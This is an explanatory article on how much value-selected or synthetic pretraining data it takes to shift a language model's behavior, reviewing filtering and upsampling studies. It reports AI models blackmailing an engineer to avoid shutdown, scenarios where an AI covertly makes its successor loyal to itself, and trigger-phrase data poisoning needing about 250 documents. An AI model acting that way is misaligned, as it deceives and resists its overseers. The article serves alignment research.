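# How much value-selected pretraining data it takes to change a language model's behavior

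## What counts as a dose and what counts as a response

Developers first train a large language model to continue passages from a very large body of text, and later train it to act as an assistant. The first phase, pretraining, supplies most of the model's knowledge and also seems to shape how it tends to behave. Some researchers have therefore begun to choose pretraining documents partly by the values they express. For example, they may consider whether a document favors honesty or deceit, or whether the machines in it accept or escape human oversight. In terms borrowed from pharmacology, the dose is the amount of training data treated this way, and the response is the change in behavior compared with a model trained without the treatment. Neither has one obvious unit, and some of the apparent disagreement between published results comes from the choice of unit.

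### Pretraining on a fixed budget

Text reaches the model as tokens, pieces about the size of a short word. At each point in a document the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training procedure then adjusts the network's parameters, the internal numbers that determine its output, so that the token that really came next becomes a little more probable. For a document of tokens x₁ to xₙ, training tries to make this loss small:

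L = −[log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)]

The formula does not distinguish good conduct from bad. It counts each word the same way whether a document approves of a fraud or condemns it. Values enter only through the developer's choice of which documents to include and how often.

Developers fix the total number of training tokens in advance because each token takes computing time. *Data Strategies for Large Language Models*, a survey by Xu, Hao and colleagues (2026), describes the problem as choosing sampling probabilities for the available documents, subject to a cap on total tokens. Under such a cap, adding a dose of value-selected text always displaces other text.

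Olmo 3, a family of fully open models from the Allen Institute for AI, shows how large each training stage can be. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then midtraining on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen code, mathematics and question answering, followed by a long-document stage of 50 or 100 billion tokens. These stages produce a base model, which continues text but does not yet behave like an assistant. Post-training turns it into one through supervised fine-tuning on example conversations, preference training on pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts Olmo 3's post-training at 45 billion tokens, less than 1% of its total training tokens. Midtraining has no standard definition,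 and researchers use the word for quite different set-ups. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) defines it as any phase between pretraining and post-training, usually shorter than pretraining and longer than fine-tuning.

### How a document gets a score

A corpus of trillions of tokens is too large for people to read, so scoring usually takes two steps. A capable language model first gives each document in a sample a numerical score based on a written rubric. A smaller classifier, trained to reproduce those scores, then scores the rest of the corpus.

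*Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) includes its full rubric for scoring text from 0 (safe) to 5 (highly unsafe). Mild profanity or a passing mention of alcohol gets a 1, prejudiced remarks without aggressive intent get a 3, and hate speech, violent threats or instructions for illegal harm get a 5. Each document gets the highest score that applies, so one bad sentence can determine the score of a long page. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini scored a sample. The team scored the full corpus with both a 7-billion-parameter language model and a fine-tuned classifier, and kept the higher score because they preferred losing harmless text to letting harmful text through.

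Scorers make mistakes. One small model that Maini and colleagues tried gave a 4 to an article about motorized sunglasses for self-harm and radiation exposure, and another gave a 3 to kindergarten Christmas worksheets for "illegal activity". Writing style can also change a score. Xu and colleagues cite a finding that rewriting documents in the style of Wikipedia reverses how FineWeb-Edu, a widely used classifier of educational value, classifies about 7% of them. Any dose based on scores therefore includes some documents that lack the property being scored and misses others that have it.

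A safety score doesn't measure values. The rubric has no criterion for honesty or for how an AI in a story treats the people in charge of it, so a cheerful story about a robot that lies to its engineers might well pass with a 0. Two recent works come closer to measuring values. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) proposes placing every document in psychologist Shalom Schwartz's space of basic human values, keeping the documents within a set distance of a target, and thinning out those that reinforce the unwanted orientation. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) scores samples of training text without a rubric, by how far they push a model's internal activity along a direction that corresponds to sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear.

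Most of the available dose experiments, however, use substitutes for value scores:

- toxicity scores, which flag abusive language;
- safety scores, such as the one above;
- keyword filters, which catch any document containing listed words or phrases;
- synthetic documents, which a language model writes to order, usually about AI systems that behave well or badly.

Some doses consist of generated documents rather than selected natural text. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) trains on generated documents that discuss a Model Spec, a developer's statement of how its model should behave. These documents stay on topic throughout, which web pages with high value scores rarely do. They probably change behavior more per token, so a dose that works with them is best read as a lower bound on how much selected web text would be needed.

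Once documents have scores, a developer can treat them in three main ways. Filtering removes documents whose scores fall on the wrong side of a cut-off. Upsampling raises the share of chosen documents by repeating them or adding synthetic ones like them. Tagging keeps a document but adds a label showing its score, so that the label can later be used to steer the model. Maini and colleagues, for example, insert a warning token at 5% of the positions in unsafe text.

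### Four measures of a dose

One experiment shows how far the measures can diverge. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, then 50 billion tokens of midtraining data. For one model, they added 5 billion tokens of synthetic documents to pretraining and 500 million to midtraining. In these documents, an AI faces a high-stakes choice and acts well.

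This is 1% of all tokens, or about 7.5 million documents. A percentage alone can mislead. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found a case in which only the absolute number of documents mattered. They planted documents that taught models an odd reaction to a trigger phrase. The same 250 documents were enough for a model with 600 million parameters, where they made up 0.0035% of the training tokens, and for one with 13 billion, where they made up 0.00016%. This result may or may not extend to broad dispositions.

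A third measure compares the treated documents with others on the same subject. Tice and colleagues built a keyword blocklist for text about AI and about menacing non-human minds, and it flagged 9.3% of the pretraining corpus, or about 46 billion tokens. By this measure, the synthetic documents make up about a tenth of the model's training text about AI. But the blocklist is broad. Passages about what an AI does when it could misbehave without consequences must be much rarer than passages that mention AI, so the synthetic share of those would be higher.

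The fourth aspect of a dose is when in training the model receives it. Tice and colleagues trained two further variants that received the well-behaved documents only late in training. One received them during midtraining, and the other in an extra stage at the end, which had 1 billion tokens, half of them synthetic. The table gives the dose for each variant, calculated from the paper's token counts.

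| | Throughout training | Midtraining only | Short final stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic tokens | 5.5 billion | 0.5 billion | 0.5 billion |
| Share of all tokens | 1% | 0.09% | 0.09% |
| Share of text about AI | about 10% | about 1% | about 1% |
| Share of the stage in which they appear | 1% | 1% | 50% |

The final-stage dose is less than one token in a thousand by the measure in the second row, but very large by the measure in the last row. The base models' behavior was more consistent with the last row. Documents that came later in training changed the misalignment rate more, even though the late variants contained a tenth as much synthetic text.

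The effect of the data's position in training is hard to isolate, because changing the position tends to change other things too. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) started the same package of safety treatments at the beginning of a 600-billion-token run, after 20% of it, or after 60%. A model that starts at 60% has only 240 billion tokens left, so its dose is smaller as well as later. The stages of training also differ in kind. *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (Mo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes midtraining as a stage with cleaner data and a new schedule for the size of each parameter adjustment. A token used in that stage may therefore not have the same effect as one used earlier.

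The phrase "a midtraining dose" can refer to very different proportions of synthetic data. In Tice and colleagues' work, 1% of the midtraining stage was synthetic. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, mixed their synthetic documents one to one with ordinary text. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) describes a stage made up entirely of synthetic documents.

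### Kinds of response

The easiest response to measure is the toxicity of generated text. Researchers have the model continue many prompts, run a toxicity classifier on the results, and report the average score or the share above some cutoff. This works on both base models and finished assistants. But if a similar classifier was also used to choose the training data, part of the measured improvement may come from the similarity between the two classifiers rather than from a real drop in toxicity.

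Two-option scenarios come closer to measuring values. Tice and colleagues wrote 4,174 of them with the help of a language model. In one, the AI is designing its own successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' specification or, covertly, to the AI's own goals. The misalignment rate is the percentage of scenarios in which the model picks the option that the evaluators count as misaligned, averaged over eight ways of laying out the question, with the answers in both orders. In the base model, the 1% dose of documents about well-behaved AI lowered this rate from 45% to 9% on questions whose scenarios the synthetic documents covered. The rate also fell from 40% to 6% on questions for which the team had generated no documents, so the model had learned more than a set of answers. The model only picks an option and does not carry it out, and Tice and colleagues say that their figures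 reflect "propensities rather than execution".

Papers usually report compliance with harmful requests as the attack success rate, the share of those requests that the model goes along with. Base models do not answer requests, so Maini and colleagues turned the requests into openings of passages and recorded whether the model completed them. The results depended heavily on when they were measured. Straight after safety-oriented instruction tuning, all of their models had success rates near zero. Differences appeared only after a further round of fine-tuning on harmless mathematics problems, which is known to weaken refusals. A model that refused everything would score perfectly on this test, so careful studies also count refusals of innocent requests.

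In agent tasks, the model uses tools to do a job and has an opportunity to misbehave along the way. Anthropic's researchers use a scenario in which a model can blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report in *Teaching Claude Why* that training on synthetic documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's account of the character it wants the model to have), together with stories about admirable AIs, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

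The same dose can change one of these responses without changing another. OpenAI's researchers trained a model about the size of their o4-mini on roughly 340 million tokens from the collection of Tice and colleagues, using either the aligned or the misaligned documents, then gave it reasoning-focused post-training. On the two-option scenarios, the models ranked in the expected order, though the differences were smaller than in the original study. On the agent tasks, averaged over the tests, their results were indistinguishable from those of a model that had not been trained on the documents. This does not contradict Anthropic's result, since the documents, the models and the later training all differed, but it does mean that a claim such as "340 million tokens are enough" is meaningless unless the test is specified.

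All four kinds of response concern disposition, meaning what a model tends to do when several actions are open to it. Data selection can also target knowledge separately. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) filtered pretraining data to keep a model from learning hazardous biology, and measured success with questions about the subject. A model can also know a rule and not follow it. Baines and colleagues built a fictional shipping office in which the model assigns crews to trading runs, either by the rules of a charter or by the lowest price. After training on 190 million tokens of documents about the charter, and on practice examples in which the charter and the lowest price favored the same crew, the model picked the charter's crew in 90% of the cases where the two conflicted. When 2% of the practice examples favored the cheaper crew instead, the figure fell to 13%. The two versions still recited the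 charter, and said they preferred it, about equally often, so an evaluation consisting only of questions would have missed the change.

Filtering data can also make it hard to tell a change in disposition from a change in understanding. When Tice and colleagues filtered out the text about AI, the misalignment rate dropped from 45% to 31%. The filtered model may have a better disposition, or it may understand less of what the scenarios are about. Tice and colleagues call it "likely ignorant" of the considerations behind deceptive behavior.

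### Four shapes a curve can take

Suppose a developer trains several models with increasing doses and plots the response against the dose. In the simplest case, the response is proportional to the dose, so every additional billion tokens produces the same change. The developer can then keep treating more data for as long as the improvement justifies the cost, and can expect even a small dose to have a small effect.

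A saturating curve rises early and then flattens, which suggests using a modest dose and spending the rest of the budget elsewhere. Whether a curve looks flat can depend on the scale of the vertical axis. In one experiment by Kutasov and colleagues, which used chat transcripts rather than pretraining documents, about 29 million tokens reduced misbehavior from 22% to 3%, and about 85 million reduced it to 1%. The extra data lowered the rate by only two percentage points, but that was two thirds of the remaining misbehavior.

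With a threshold, little happens below a certain dose and a lot happens just above it. Researchers who run a pilot study with too little data will then wrongly conclude that the method fails. Souly and colleagues, for example, found that 100 planted documents did not produce the trigger reaction but 250 reliably did.

A reversing curve is the most awkward for a developer, because the best dose is below the maximum and more treatment past that point makes the model worse. In one example from Maini and colleagues, a model pretrained on unfiltered web text complied with 38.8% of harmful requests after the mathematics fine-tuning, while one pretrained only on documents with a safety score of 0 complied with 43.8%. Sam and colleagues also found that safe-only pretraining produced the least safe of their base models under ordinary text generation.

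Telling these shapes apart takes several doses, and many experiments test only one. Tice and colleagues compare 1% synthetic documents with none, which gives two points, and any of the four curves can pass through two points. Baines and colleagues test a wider range, with midtraining doses from 1 million to 1 billion tokens. The choice of horizontal axis matters as much as the number of doses. When the results of Souly and colleagues are plotted against the share of training tokens, each model size appears to have its own threshold, and the thresholds differ by more than a factor of twenty, but they coincide when the same results are plotted against the number of documents.

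## Removing low-scoring documents

A filter is easy to test at several doses because each new dose just requires changing the score cut-off and retraining the model. By 2021, researchers had done this with toxicity scores on models that are tiny by today's standards, and they tested more doses than most later experiments have. Toxicity is a distant proxy for values, so the shapes of their dose-response curves are only a first guess at the shapes for honesty or loyalty.

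### What a filter leaves behind

The model learns from the text that remains after the developer chooses how much to remove. Let p be the prevalence, the share of the corpus that actually has the unwanted property. Recall, R, is the share of documents with that property that the filter removes. Precision, P, is the share of removed documents that actually have the property.

The filter catches bad documents amounting to pR of the corpus. They make up only a fraction P of everything it removes, so the total removed is pR/P. The bad documents it misses amount to p(1 − R), in a corpus that has shrunk to 1 − pR/P. Therefore:

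remaining bad share = p(1 − R) / (1 − pR/P)

If 5% of the documents in a corpus are bad, a filter with a recall of 0.9 and a precision of 0.5 removes 9% of the corpus, half of it harmless. About 0.55% of the remaining documents are still bad, a ninefold reduction. In a training run of 500 billion tokens, though, that leaves about 2.7 billion bad tokens, far more text than the 250 documents Souly and colleagues used to plant a trigger.

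A stricter cut-off raises recall and usually lowers precision. With a recall of 0.99 and a precision of 0.2, the filter would remove about 25% of the same corpus, and four fifths of the removed documents would be harmless. Bad documents would make up 0.07% of what remained. Compared with the looser cut-off, the developer would remove not quite three times as much text and leave an eighth as much bad material. Two filters that remove equal shares of a corpus can also leave very different amounts of bad material, so knowing that a developer removed 10% is weak evidence about the dose.

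Counting documents instead of tokens also distorts estimates of how much data a filter removes. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) examined two standard corpora, C4 (a cleaned collection of web pages) and the Pile (a mixture of 22 sources, including books, code and scientific papers). Documents with high toxicity scores were about 2.5 times as long as average in C4 and 3.5 times as long in the Pile. A filter that removes 5% of documents because of high toxicity scores therefore removes well over 5% of the tokens.

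Because the token budget is fixed, something has to replace the removed documents, usually repeats of the remaining data. Longpre and colleagues trained every model for the same number of steps, about 185 billion tokens in all, so a smaller corpus meant more repetition. *Deep Ignorance* likewise trained its filtered models for slightly more than one pass over the data, to match the 550 billion tokens of the unfiltered model. For one variant, it replaced the documents removed from midtraining with others that contained the same suspicious biology terms but that a classifier had judged harmless, which kept the amount of scientific text roughly constant.

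If training repeats the remaining documents to make up for the removed ones, filtering also mildly upsamples them. Removing 39% of a corpus then gives each remaining document 1.6 times its original weight, and that extra weight may account for part of any change in the model's behavior.

### Toxicity filters at several cut-offs

Longpre and colleagues trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on C4 filtered at five toxicity cut-offs. Perspective API, a classifier trained on comments from online forums, scored each document from 0 to 1 for how likely it was to be toxic.

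The table gives percentage changes from the model trained on unfiltered C4. Toxic generation combines two measures. The first is the chance that at least one of 25 continuations of a prompt is toxic, tested with both toxic and harmless prompts. The second is the rate of toxic continuations to prompts that mention gender, race or religion. Toxicity identification measures how well the model recognizes toxic text after fine-tuning on that task. Question answering covers a broad set of tests unrelated to toxicity.

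| Cut-off | Data kept | Toxic generation | Toxicity identification | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 98% | 0.0 | −0.7 | +0.2 |
| 0.9 | 95% | −9.0 | −0.9 | −0.7 |
| 0.7 | 86% | −23.8 | −1.6 | −1.2 |
| 0.5 | 76% | −35.0 | −1.8 | −2.0 |
| 0.3 | 61% | −52.1 | −5.2 | −2.7 |

Removing the most toxic 2% of the data had no measurable effect. The steepest decline came between the 0.95 and 0.9 cut-offs, where each further percentage point of data removed cut toxic generation by about 3%. From the 0.7 cut-off down, each point cut it by a little over 1%, and the decline stayed close to linear, with no sign of leveling off even after removing two fifths of the corpus.

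On the Pile, the reduction in toxic generation levels off as more data is removed. The same five cut-offs removed between 1% and 40% of the data, and toxic generation fell by 2%, 9%, 18%, 27% and 31%. The last step removed another fifth of the corpus but added only four points to the reduction. When the prompt was toxic, the chance of a toxic continuation fell only from 89% to 79% over the whole range. The same scoring tool and model size produced a nearly proportional curve on another corpus.

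The effect of filtering on toxicity identification is less clear. On C4, the loss stays under 2% until the strictest cut-off, where it jumps to 5%. This looks like a threshold, though The Pile shows no such jump and there is only one model at each point. The paper also reports slightly different results for the unfiltered C4 model in two places, with scores of 91.2 and 93.1 on the same identification test, so differences of a point or two may well be noise.

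Longpre and colleagues suggest that question answering may have got worse because less data remained. This is probably not the whole explanation, because their quality filter, discussed below, removed more than half of C4 and question answering still improved slightly.

An earlier sweep in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) went further, training 1.4-billion-parameter models on C4 filtered at Perspective cut-offs of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05. The middle columns of the table give the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25. The last two columns give the loss, or prediction error, on the documents least and most likely to be toxic.

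| Cut-off | Documents kept | Harmless prompts | Toxic prompts | Loss, least toxic text | Loss, most toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 44% | 87% | 2.30 | 2.62 |
| 0.2 | 85% | 28% | 63% | 2.33 | 3.16 |
| 0.1 | 57% | 20% | 56% | 2.32 | 3.28 |
| 0.05 | 22% | 17% | 41% | 2.47 | 3.52 |

The effect of removing documents diminishes as more are removed. On harmless prompts, removing the first 15% of documents lowered the rate from 44% to 28%, and removing another 63% lowered it only to 17%. Similarly, more than half of the total rise in loss on toxic text occurred at the mildest cut-off.

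However, the cut-offs in the two studies are not comparable. A cut-off of 0.2 kept 85% of C4 in the earlier study, while the looser cut-off of 0.3 kept only 61% in the later one. This is at least partly because Longpre and colleagues began with a version of C4 that still contained the pages its creators normally remove with a list of offensive words. The effect of a cut-off depends on the scoring tool and the corpus, so it is a poor measure for comparing how much filtering different studies did.

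Some of the flattening also comes from how toxicity was measured. Both teams used Perspective API to filter the data and to judge the output. Welbl and colleagues also asked people to rate samples, and the human ratings confirmed that filtering reduced toxicity. But when Perspective scored outputs from the heavily treated models as very likely toxic, people judged most of them harmless. With the strictest filter, 30% of the outputs that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay". Further filtering can't reduce the measured rate below the level these false alarms produce.

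False alarms matter on the input side too, because they affect some subjects and speakers much more than others. After filtering, prediction error rose more for text about female actors than for text about male actors, and more for tweets in African-American English than for those in white-aligned English. The formula does not capture these differences, because it applies a single precision of 0.5 to the whole corpus.

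In the same paper, Welbl and colleagues left the training data unchanged and filtered the model's output instead. They generated up to four continuations and kept the first that a separate classifier rated as clean. This reduced the toxicity rate to 5% on harmless prompts and 31% on toxic ones, better than discarding 78% of the corpus. A developer who only wants less toxic output therefore has little reason to filter pretraining data that strictly, and the case for filtering it has to rest on changes that an output check cannot make.

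### Why a quality filter raised toxicity

In a second sweep on C4, Longpre and colleagues filtered documents by a quality score from a classifier that separates text resembling Wikipedia, books and a few chosen websites from other text. Removing the lowest-scoring 9% of the data raised toxic generation by 7%. Removing 16%, 27% and 54% raised it by 10%, 11% and 10% respectively, so the effect had leveled off by the time 16% was removed.

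The likely mechanism is a change in the mix of genres. Documents with high toxicity scores had higher quality scores than documents with low ones. Books are the clearest example, since they contain well-edited prose but also swearing, insults and sex. When filtering removes advertisements and garbled pages and the token budget stays fixed, text like this makes up a larger share of the data. Experiments that removed whole sources from the Pile fit this explanation. Removing books, which make up 7% of the text, lowered toxic generation by 6%, while removing Wikipedia, which makes up 2%, raised it by 4%.

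Genre doesn't fully explain the behavior, though. Reversing the filter to remove the highest-quality 27% of C4 also raised toxic generation by 10%. If genre were the full explanation, toxic generation should have fallen. Longpre and colleagues conclude that a single quality dimension cannot explain the behavior.

The unfiltered model used for comparison may also have scored a little low by chance. Its results are one of the two sets for unfiltered C4 mentioned above, and against the other set the increases shrink to between 3% and 6%. I would not rely on the size of the effect, but its direction is consistent across all four cut-offs. This is enough to show that a filter can fail to improve, or can worsen, a property that its designers never scored.

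The same will hold for a value score. A filter that penalizes depictions of cruelty would remove novels, court reports and histories of war along with text that endorses cruelty, and the model would then train on relatively more high-scoring text. Removing documents from the clean end of a scale also changes behavior. When Longpre and colleagues removed the *least* toxic 8% of C4, toxic generation rose by 16%, while toxicity identification and question answering both improved slightly.

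### Removing a subject

Filters aimed at a body of knowledge have worked better. *Deep Ignorance* tested models with 6.9 billion parameters on biology that could help someone build a weapon. Its stronger filter removed any document containing at least two terms from a blocklist, which came to 8.4% of pretraining documents and 9.4% of midtraining documents. The filtered models did no better than chance on questions without listed answer options, though they could still use the missing facts when a passage in the prompt supplied them. Their general abilities showed no visible decline.

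Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, removed text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the pretraining data of Anthropic models. Accuracy on a test of harmful capabilities fell by 33% relative to a random-guessing baseline, with useful abilities intact. This was a substantial reduction, but the models still scored well above chance.

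Both experiments tested too few doses to draw a curve. Rathi and Radford (2026) come closer to one in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge and trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. They tried removing whole documents and also removing single tokens. In the token method, a classifier marks the medical words and phrases in a page, and training either skips those tokens when computing the loss or replaces them with a placeholder.

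The largest model trained with medical tokens replaced predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. When whole documents were filtered instead, the fraction was about 1/30. Both fractions shrank as models grew. Filtering tokens is more precise because a page on hydroponics with one sentence about salmonella loses only that sentence.

Rathi and Radford tested the effect of classifier errors by flipping a growing fraction of the labels at random and retraining. Even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective when the labels were good, but further errors made little difference once the labels were already bad. Apparently, models can learn the unwanted knowledge from the few documents that the filter misses. To compensate for a poor classifier, they set the cut-off for very high recall, accepting that this would remove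 more harmless documents. Large enough models could relearn the harmless material from what was left, though the strictest filters still reduced general performance somewhat.

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of documents matters. The study used models that learn to fill in missing amino acids in protein sequences, much as a text model learns to predict words. The researchers removed nested sets of viral proteins from the pretraining data. The smallest set contained only proteins from human-infecting viruses, and the largest contained all viral proteins and their close relatives.

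At 650 million parameters, removing 0.11% of the entries raised the loss on viral proteins by 0.102 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms). Removing 4.8%, about 42 times as many, raised it by 0.161 nats, only 1.6 times as much. The increase levels off this early because the narrowest filter already removed the retroviruses that infect humans. Retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, accounted for most of the increase in loss, and the unfiltered models had predicted them best.

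Here too the effect grew with model size, at every step from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. The gap widened because the unfiltered models improved faster on viral proteins, not because the filtered models got worse. On a test of predicting the effects of mutations, filtered models gained only 36% as much from scaling as unfiltered models did on viral proteins, but 99% as much on other proteins. Maiwald and colleagues trained one model per setting. They could undo the filter, even at the largest size, by fine-tuning on the removed families for less than $80 of computing.

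### Why dispositions may be harder to remove

*Deep Ignorance* hypothesizes that filtering works better against precise knowledge, such as facts about viral proteins or medicine, than against propensities such as toxicity, rudeness or willingness to go along with a harmful request. Precise knowledge would come from a small subset of documents, so removing them would leave nothing to learn it from, while a propensity could emerge from almost any text because it requires no such knowledge. The hypothesis was prompted by a difference in tampering results. Models pretrained on biology-filtered data resisted later tampering well, but when the same team attacked the models of Maini and colleagues, the versions pretrained on filtered text were not consistently harder to corrupt than the unfiltered ones.

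Rathi and Radford also argue that a model never trained on medical terms can detect that a medical question is unfamiliar, but can't detect toxic speech this way because its words also occur in harmless contexts that every filter keeps. They tested the medical part of this argument by training their models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones. The model with medical tokens replaced refused new health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing more ordinary requests. The document-filtered model refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. So even for knowledge, the benefit depends on whether the filter replaces tokens or removes whole documents.

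How learning spreads may matter more than either point. Maiwald and colleagues found that removing some viral families from the training data mostly did not impair a model on the families that remained, and that models mostly did not learn about a missing family from related ones. Dispositions seem to spread more widely than this kind of knowledge. In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, documents about well-behaved AI changed choices in scenarios that no document covered. If the effects of good examples spread this way, the effects of bad examples that slip past a filter probably do too, and a residue of 0.55% would then matter well beyond its own subject.

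Another worry is that a model needs some examples of bad conduct in its training data to learn to avoid it. Maini and colleagues suggest this, as do Kenneth Li and colleagues, who varied the amount of toxic text in pretraining. The safe-only model of Sam and colleagues performed poorly, which is at least consistent with this idea. Models trained on heavily filtered C4 also became worse at identifying toxicity, which is weak evidence for it.

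Still, the contrast between filtering for knowledge and filtering for values is easy to overstate. Filtering halved toxic generation on C4, and Tice and colleagues lowered the misalignment rate by filtering out text about AI. The experiments also differ in what they measure. Knowledge experiments mostly test how well a model predicts or recalls the removed subject, which is close to measuring its exposure to that subject, while toxicity and misalignment tests measure what a model does with everything it has learned. A fair comparison would apply a knowledge filter and a values filter of equal recall to the same corpus, but none of these studies does so. Rathi and Radford expect their findings to extend to filtering for misalignment, such as removing stories about AI systems that turn on people, but they offer this as a hypothesis.

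### When the flagged examples go and the behavior stays

The most direct report of filters failing to remove dispositions comes from post-training, where the datasets are far smaller and easier to inspect. If a model picks up a bad habit during supervised fine-tuning, the natural fix is to delete the example responses that show the habit and train again. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* (June 2026), an informal note from its interpretability team, reports that this "frequently works surprisingly poorly". The team considers seven hypotheses for why and studies three traits that Gemini, unlike other models, shows after supervised fine-tuning: negative emotion, confusion about the date, and blackmail in a highly contrived test scenario.

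The residual-share formula suggests that the filter may have missed some examples and that a few were enough to produce the habit. Another possible explanation is that the habit was never in the fine-tuning data. A companion note, Google DeepMind's *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties*, makes this plausible. The team applied Gemini's fine-tuning data to a model that had only been pretrained, and concluded that most safety-relevant properties seem to come from pretraining and supervised fine-tuning together, with reinforcement learning contributing little. If the habit came from pretraining, filtering the fine-tuning examples could not remove it. The team warns against assuming that other model families, or even future versions of Gemini, work the same way.

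A third candidate, which also applies to pretraining filters, is that a model may learn a trait from examples other than the ones that display it. Rathi and Radford concede that their classifier finds text *about* medicine, while some of the text that improves a model's medical ability may contain no medical knowledge. The recall term in the formula would then measure the wrong set of documents, and a filter could remove 99% of the documents that display a trait but leave most of the influence in place. They suggest filtering instead by each document's estimated effect on the trained model. The sycophancy scores in *Don't Blame The Preferences* are a step in that direction.

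## Adding or repeating high-scoring documents

Filtering only reduces unwanted text, so a developer who wants a model to train on more examples of good conduct has to add or repeat documents that contain them. Tice and colleagues tried filtering and adding documents on the same corpus, and adding changed the base model's choices far more.

### The arithmetic of repetition

Suppose a fraction s of the corpus scores above a cut-off, and the developer includes each of those documents k times instead of once. For every token of the original corpus, the new one has ks tokens of chosen text and 1 − s tokens of other text, or 1 + (k − 1)s in all. Therefore:

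share of chosen text = ks / (1 + (k − 1)s)

With s = 0.1% and k = 10, this is 0.01 / 1.009, or about 1%. The share grows almost in proportion to the number of copies at first, then more slowly because the copies also enlarge the corpus. A hundred copies would make up 9% of the corpus, and a thousand would make up 50%. Under a fixed token budget, ten copies displace less than 1% of the other text.

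The number of copies needed depends on how rare the documents are. In a 500-billion-token corpus, a 1% share is 5 billion tokens. To reach it, each document would have to appear about 10 times if 500 million tokens (0.1% of the corpus) qualified, and about 1,000 times if only 5 million did.

A thousand copies of one document should teach a model much less than a thousand different documents. After a few passes the model predicts the repeated document well, so its loss is low and another pass barely changes the parameters. Part of that change only memorizes the exact wording, which doesn't help in situations the document doesn't describe. Different documents that depict the same kind of conduct differ in everything else, so the conduct is what the model can learn from all of them.

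We can't tell from this argument how quickly repeated documents lose their effect on a model's dispositions, and the main experiments don't measure it. Baines and colleagues trained their models on every document four times at every dose. Tice and colleagues generated about as many tokens as they used, so each document appeared roughly once.

Repetition also multiplies scoring errors. A filtering mistake removes one harmless document, but an upsampling mistake can add ten copies of an irrelevant one. If only half the chosen documents have the wanted property and they make up 1% of the corpus, only 0.5% of the corpus is useful text.

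Natural documents that show AI systems behaving well may be too scarce for repetition to work. Tice and colleagues hand-labeled 529 documents to test their blocklist, and they describe natural accounts of well-behaved AI among them as "rare instances". They had language models write new ones instead, which cost about $500 per billion tokens. At that price, the full 5.5 billion tokens would cost less than $3,000, compared with roughly $35,000 in computing to train each model.

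### Two sets of documents about AI

Tice and colleagues first had Claude Opus 4.5 write the test questions. It wrote 2,671 about the risks discussed in blog posts, essays and podcast transcripts on AI safety, and another 1,503 from the chapters of a textbook. For each question in the first set, other language models then wrote about 2,800 documents in which an AI in a similar situation takes the aligned action, and about as many in which it takes the misaligned one. The documents were written as news reports, research papers, lecture transcripts, film summaries and science fiction, and averaged about 740 tokens. The aligned ones often show the AI considering the misaligned action and explain why it decides against it. Tice and colleagues generated no documents for the textbook questions.

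The table gives misalignment rates in percent. The last two columns give the rates on the article questions after post-training, first without a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) and then with one that calls the model a "helpful, honest, and harmless" assistant.

| Treatment | Base model, article questions | Base model, textbook questions | Assistant, no system prompt | Assistant, with system prompt |
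|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 40 | 35 | 34 |
| Text about AI filtered out | 31 | 22 | 31 | 28 |
| Misaligned documents throughout | 51 | 40 | 27 | 21 |
| Misaligned documents, midtraining only | 67 | 60 | 45 | 42 |
| Misaligned documents, short final stage | 74 | 68 | 46 | 43 |
| Aligned documents throughout | 9 | 6 | 13 | 9 |
| Aligned documents, midtraining only | 6 | 4 | 24 | 14 |
| Aligned documents, short final stage | 1 | 1 | 15 | 9 |
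| Filter, and aligned documents throughout | 4 | 4 | 16 | 7 |
| Filter, and aligned documents in midtraining only | 2 | 1 | 20 | 13 |
| Filter, and aligned documents in short final stage | 3 | 2 | 12 | 12 |

The untreated base model scored 45%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, and it also had the strongest tendency to choose an option by its position. Its score therefore doesn't show much inclination to misbehave. The aligned documents may have given the model a clear preference where it had little before, which is probably easier than reversing an existing preference.

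Misaligned documents spread throughout training had a weak effect. They raised the misalignment rate by six points on the article questions and not at all on the textbook questions, while the same amount of aligned text lowered the two rates by 36 and 34 points. Tice and colleagues conclude that the presence of good examples matters more than the absence of bad ones. But misaligned documents in the final stage raised the rates by 29 and 28 points, which makes this asymmetry look less general. In the run that received misaligned documents throughout, the misalignment rate dropped substantially in the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, although the proportion of these documents stayed the same. The team found no error in the set-up that would explain the drop.

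The good results on the textbook questions partly address the objection that the documents were written to match the test. But the same language model wrote both sets of questions in the same two-option format, and both cover much the same risks, such as deception and resistance to oversight.

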